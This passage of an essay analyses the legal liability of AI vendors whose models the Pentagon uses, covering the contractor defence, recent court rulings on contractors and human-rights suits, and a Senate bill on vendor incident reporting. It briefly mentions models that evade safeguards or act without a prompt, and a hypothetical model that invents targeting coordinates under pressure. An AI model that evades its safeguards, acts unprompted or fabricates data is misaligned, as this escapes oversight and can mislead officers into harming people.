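The warning also has to reach the right people. Courts have often rejected the contractor defence in asbestos cases, where the Navy maintained that nothing stopped manufacturers from warning about the hazard. An AI developer that sells through an integrator may send its test results to the integrator's lawyers and never know whether any officer read them.

The Pentagon has given vendors a reason to say less. Emil Michael held it against Anthropic that the company had criticised publicly and had asked about the Venezuela raid. A private warning to the Pentagon still meets the defence's third condition, but a cautious sales department may now prefer a short, bland warning to a frank one. Scalia added that condition to keep vendors from holding back what they know about risks.

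### Contractors in combat

The *Boyle* case arose from a training flight. For years, some courts gave contractors much broader protection in war zones by extending the government's immunity for combat activities to them. The Supreme Court rejected that extension in April 2026.

The case began at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016, when a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the Fluor Corporation set off a suicide bomb that killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, had confronted him and suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber, who made the bomb on the base with tools he didn't need for his job. Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law. An appeals court held that federal law barred the suit, even if Fluor had disobeyed the military, because the suit arose from combat activities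 under military command.

The Supreme Court reversed that result six to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the combat exception protects the government and does not itself apply to contractors. Federal law did not bar Hencely's claim, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he sued over. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would rethink their prices and the risks they accept.

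This ruling poses a greater legal risk to vendors that do more after delivery. If OpenAI's engineers promised to keep a filter working and carelessly left it off, an injured American soldier could argue that nobody in the military authorised leaving it off. Anthropic has less to do with Claude once it is on a classified network, so a jury would have less of the company's conduct to examine.

The families of people killed in a strike would have a weaker case than Hencely's. They could argue that the military never asked Anthropic to train Claude badly, but they would have to prove that the training caused the deaths. Anthropic would reply that the file was out of date or that the officer should have checked it. The trial would soon be about the officer's decision, and Thomas left room to bar suits that challenge the military's own decisions on the battlefield. Justice Samuel Alito would have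 barred Hencely's suit too, partly because Fluor was likely to blame the military, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders, as an AI vendor would also have reason to do.

### Secrets and the choice of targets

A family that got past these defences would still need evidence, most of which would be secret. The government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would endanger national security. The Supreme Court accepted this privilege in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. If a case can't go on without the secret material, the judge may dismiss it, even if the government isn't being sued. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit voted six to five to dismiss a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of planning flights that took CIA prisoners to be tortured.

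In a suit over an AI-assisted strike, the secret material would include the prompts, the model's answers and the reasons for choosing the target. A judge might dismiss the case to protect the vendor, because an innocent vendor couldn't clear itself without showing the jury the model's answers.

Judges are also reluctant to decide whether the military chose the right target. American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, and the owner sued the government, denying any link to terrorism or chemical weapons. The D.C. Circuit held in 2010 that courts could not judge whether the strike was justified. A vendor would also cite this reasoning if the case against it depended on showing that an officer had made a mistake.

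### The verdict against CACI

One American jury has held a contractor liable for its part in wartime abuse. The US government hired CACI to provide interrogation services at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Three Iraqi former prisoners sued the company in 2008, and in November 2024 the jury found it liable for conspiring to torture and mistreat them. The jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict*. The appeals court upheld the total of $42 million in March 2026.

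The men had sued under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which allows foreigners to bring certain claims in federal court over violations of international law. In June the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) that judges may not create new claims under the statute. On 28 August, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), the Fourth Circuit withdrew the earlier ruling and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case, without finding that the jury had misjudged the evidence.

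The plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), a 30 November statement from their lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights. They argue that theirs is among the claims the justices left open under the statute. In the appeals court, they had compared CACI's conduct to piracy, one of three eighteenth-century offences that the justices did not rule out. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum replied that piracy means robbery at sea. The petition seems unlikely to succeed.

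The case survived more than 25 motions to dismiss before it reached a jury. CACI was also much more closely linked to the abuse than an AI vendor usually is to harm from the use of its system. CACI had asked the government to reimburse whatever it had to pay, but the Fourth Circuit dismissed that request as moot, so who would ultimately have paid remains unsettled.

### Aiding a crime by supplying the technology

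The *Cisco* ruling affects AI vendors even more directly, because it concerned surveillance technology. The plaintiffs said Cisco had developed tools that the Chinese government used to identify and arrest them for their religious beliefs. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue Cisco under the Alien Tort Statute for helping the government. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which lets victims sue anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, does not cover those who assist the torturer.

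A foreigner whom a government tracks down with an American company's model now has very little basis, other than state law, for suing the company in federal court. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs are still pursuing state-law claims.

Criminal law still covers people who knowingly help others commit crimes. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it made into mustard gas. The same principle could apply to an executive who keeps serving a military unit after learning that it uses the company's model to select civilians for attack. American prosecutors are unlikely to charge a company for helping their own armed forces, so the risk of prosecution is mostly abroad.

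Proving what the executive knew would be difficult. After the Minab strike, Amodei admitted that he didn't know exactly how the military had used Claude. This was embarrassing for a company that presents itself as careful, but not knowing would help an executive's defense in a criminal case. A vendor that reads the usage logs may learn of a crime and then have to act or share the blame. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should look for harm despite this risk, but no court enforces the principles.

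### What shareholders, directors and Congress can find out

Investors learn what is likely to affect the value of their shares, so Anthropic had to warn them that its dispute with the Pentagon might damage its reputation. It would not have to describe a military strike that had no effect on its business, and securities rules exempt classified information from disclosure anyway. Investors who disliked what they read might not be able to do much about it. For example, the two founders of Google hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet.

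Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation adds a little accountability. Delaware law requires these companies to report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have pursued their public purpose. Shareholders with a large enough stake, generally at least 2%, can sue the directors for failing to weigh that purpose against profit, but people harmed by a model can't sue on this basis.

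Directors can ask managers anything, but a manager with a security clearance may be legally barred from answering. A company cleared for secret work must have certain senior people cleared, and its board can formally exclude the other directors from classified information. Even cleared directors have no right to operational details that the Pentagon thinks they don't need. The board can therefore properly judge whether the contract was wise, but it probably can't judge a particular use of the system.

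The Pentagon's inspector general can see far more, including the prompts if someone kept them, and can subpoena the vendor's documents. Apart from the secretary's power to block some investigations, the main limitation is that an inspector general can only make recommendations, which the department may reject. The public may see only a censored report.

Congressional committees can take secret testimony from both the Pentagon and the vendor, then change the law or withhold money, but whether they do depends on the majority. Senator Gillibrand's office reported that Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected an amendment that would have required accountability for the cost of the Iran war and forced a vote on authorising it. Members who want to investigate a use of AI can be outvoted in the same way. The inspector general and these committees are still the best places for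 a vendor's employee to report a suspected crime, because they can lawfully receive secret information.

### Reports from the vendor to the Pentagon

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would increase oversight of the Pentagon's AI vendors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more.

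These companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models and who has access to the weights, which are a model's trained parameters. They would have to report a national-security incident, such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that it was material. They would also have to disclose cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

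The sponsors gave different reasons. Banks wants to stop adversaries from stealing American technology and has mentioned Chinese nationals working in American AI laboratories, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Another bill in the U.S. Congress also covers theft of model weights, along with attempts by foreign adversaries to obtain sensitive information about AI models.

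The $100 million threshold needs a clear definition of "worth". In 2025 the Pentagon signed four agreements with ceilings of $200 million each, but committed only about a hundredth of that up front. All four would qualify if "worth" means the ceiling, but if it means money committed, a company could run its model on classified networks for months without reporting anything.

Vendors could report only what they know, which may leave out most of what a model does on a classified network. The bill, as Vincent describes it, does not also require the Pentagon to tell vendors about problems it finds, so a fault that officers notice could remain in the next model.

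The bill's security guidance would be voluntary. A similar amendment that the House Rules Committee published in June stated explicitly that contractors need not adopt any of the recommended safeguards. A company could follow the reporting rules and still have poor security, though the Pentagon would know about it and could buy elsewhere.

The bill would also change who answers for harm. If a vendor reported that its model invents coordinates under time pressure, the report would serve as the dated, written warning that the contractor defence requires. That would help the vendor defend itself, but officials who read the report and used the model anyway would have more trouble justifying their decision to Congress. This trade-off is probably a good one, because it would give vendors a legal reason to be frank that didn't depend on the Pentagon's goodwill.

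### Control without liability, and liability without control

For American victims, the contractor defence roughly matches liability to control. The vendor can be held liable for features it chose but has a defence for features the government ordered. If a filter that OpenAI says it controls blocks an urgent request and soldiers die, OpenAI should have to defend its choice in court. Because it wanted the final say over the filter, it can't reasonably ask for the immunity of a contractor that only followed instructions.

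A contractual prohibition such as Anthropic's is easier to defend without making the vendor liable for harm. It lets the vendor refuse certain uses but not direct the others, and refusing some uses doesn't make the vendor responsible for the rest. But if the vendor can see a prohibited use and stop it, such as a unit profiling thousands of Americans, it deserves some of the blame for doing nothing. If Congress imposed liability for that alone, though, vendors would choose not to monitor use. Congress would do better to protect vendors that promptly report what they find to an inspector general, and to hold liable those that find a breach and hide it.

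A company can reasonably be liable for harm even when it doesn't control how its product is used. A carmaker pays for faulty brakes although it never drives the car, because it controlled how the brakes were made. On the same principle, an AI vendor could fairly pay for careless training or for hiding a test result. It should not pay for an officer's decision to fire, which it could neither see nor prevent. Scalia's point about prices applies here, because a vendor liable for that decision would charge the Pentagon for the risk, and the officer would have no more reason to be careful.

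The best argument for making the vendor pay anyway is that the victims may otherwise get nothing. But if officials insist on making the decision, the government should pay for their mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a defence bill in Congress that would let only federal employees or the armed forces decide to fire certain missile defences, partly out of fear that contractors might switch them off. Congress has done much less about paying for mistakes. It has authorised up to $3 million a year for voluntary payments to civilians harmed by American military operations. That annual total is less than a quarter of what the jury awarded each of the men from Abu Ghraib.
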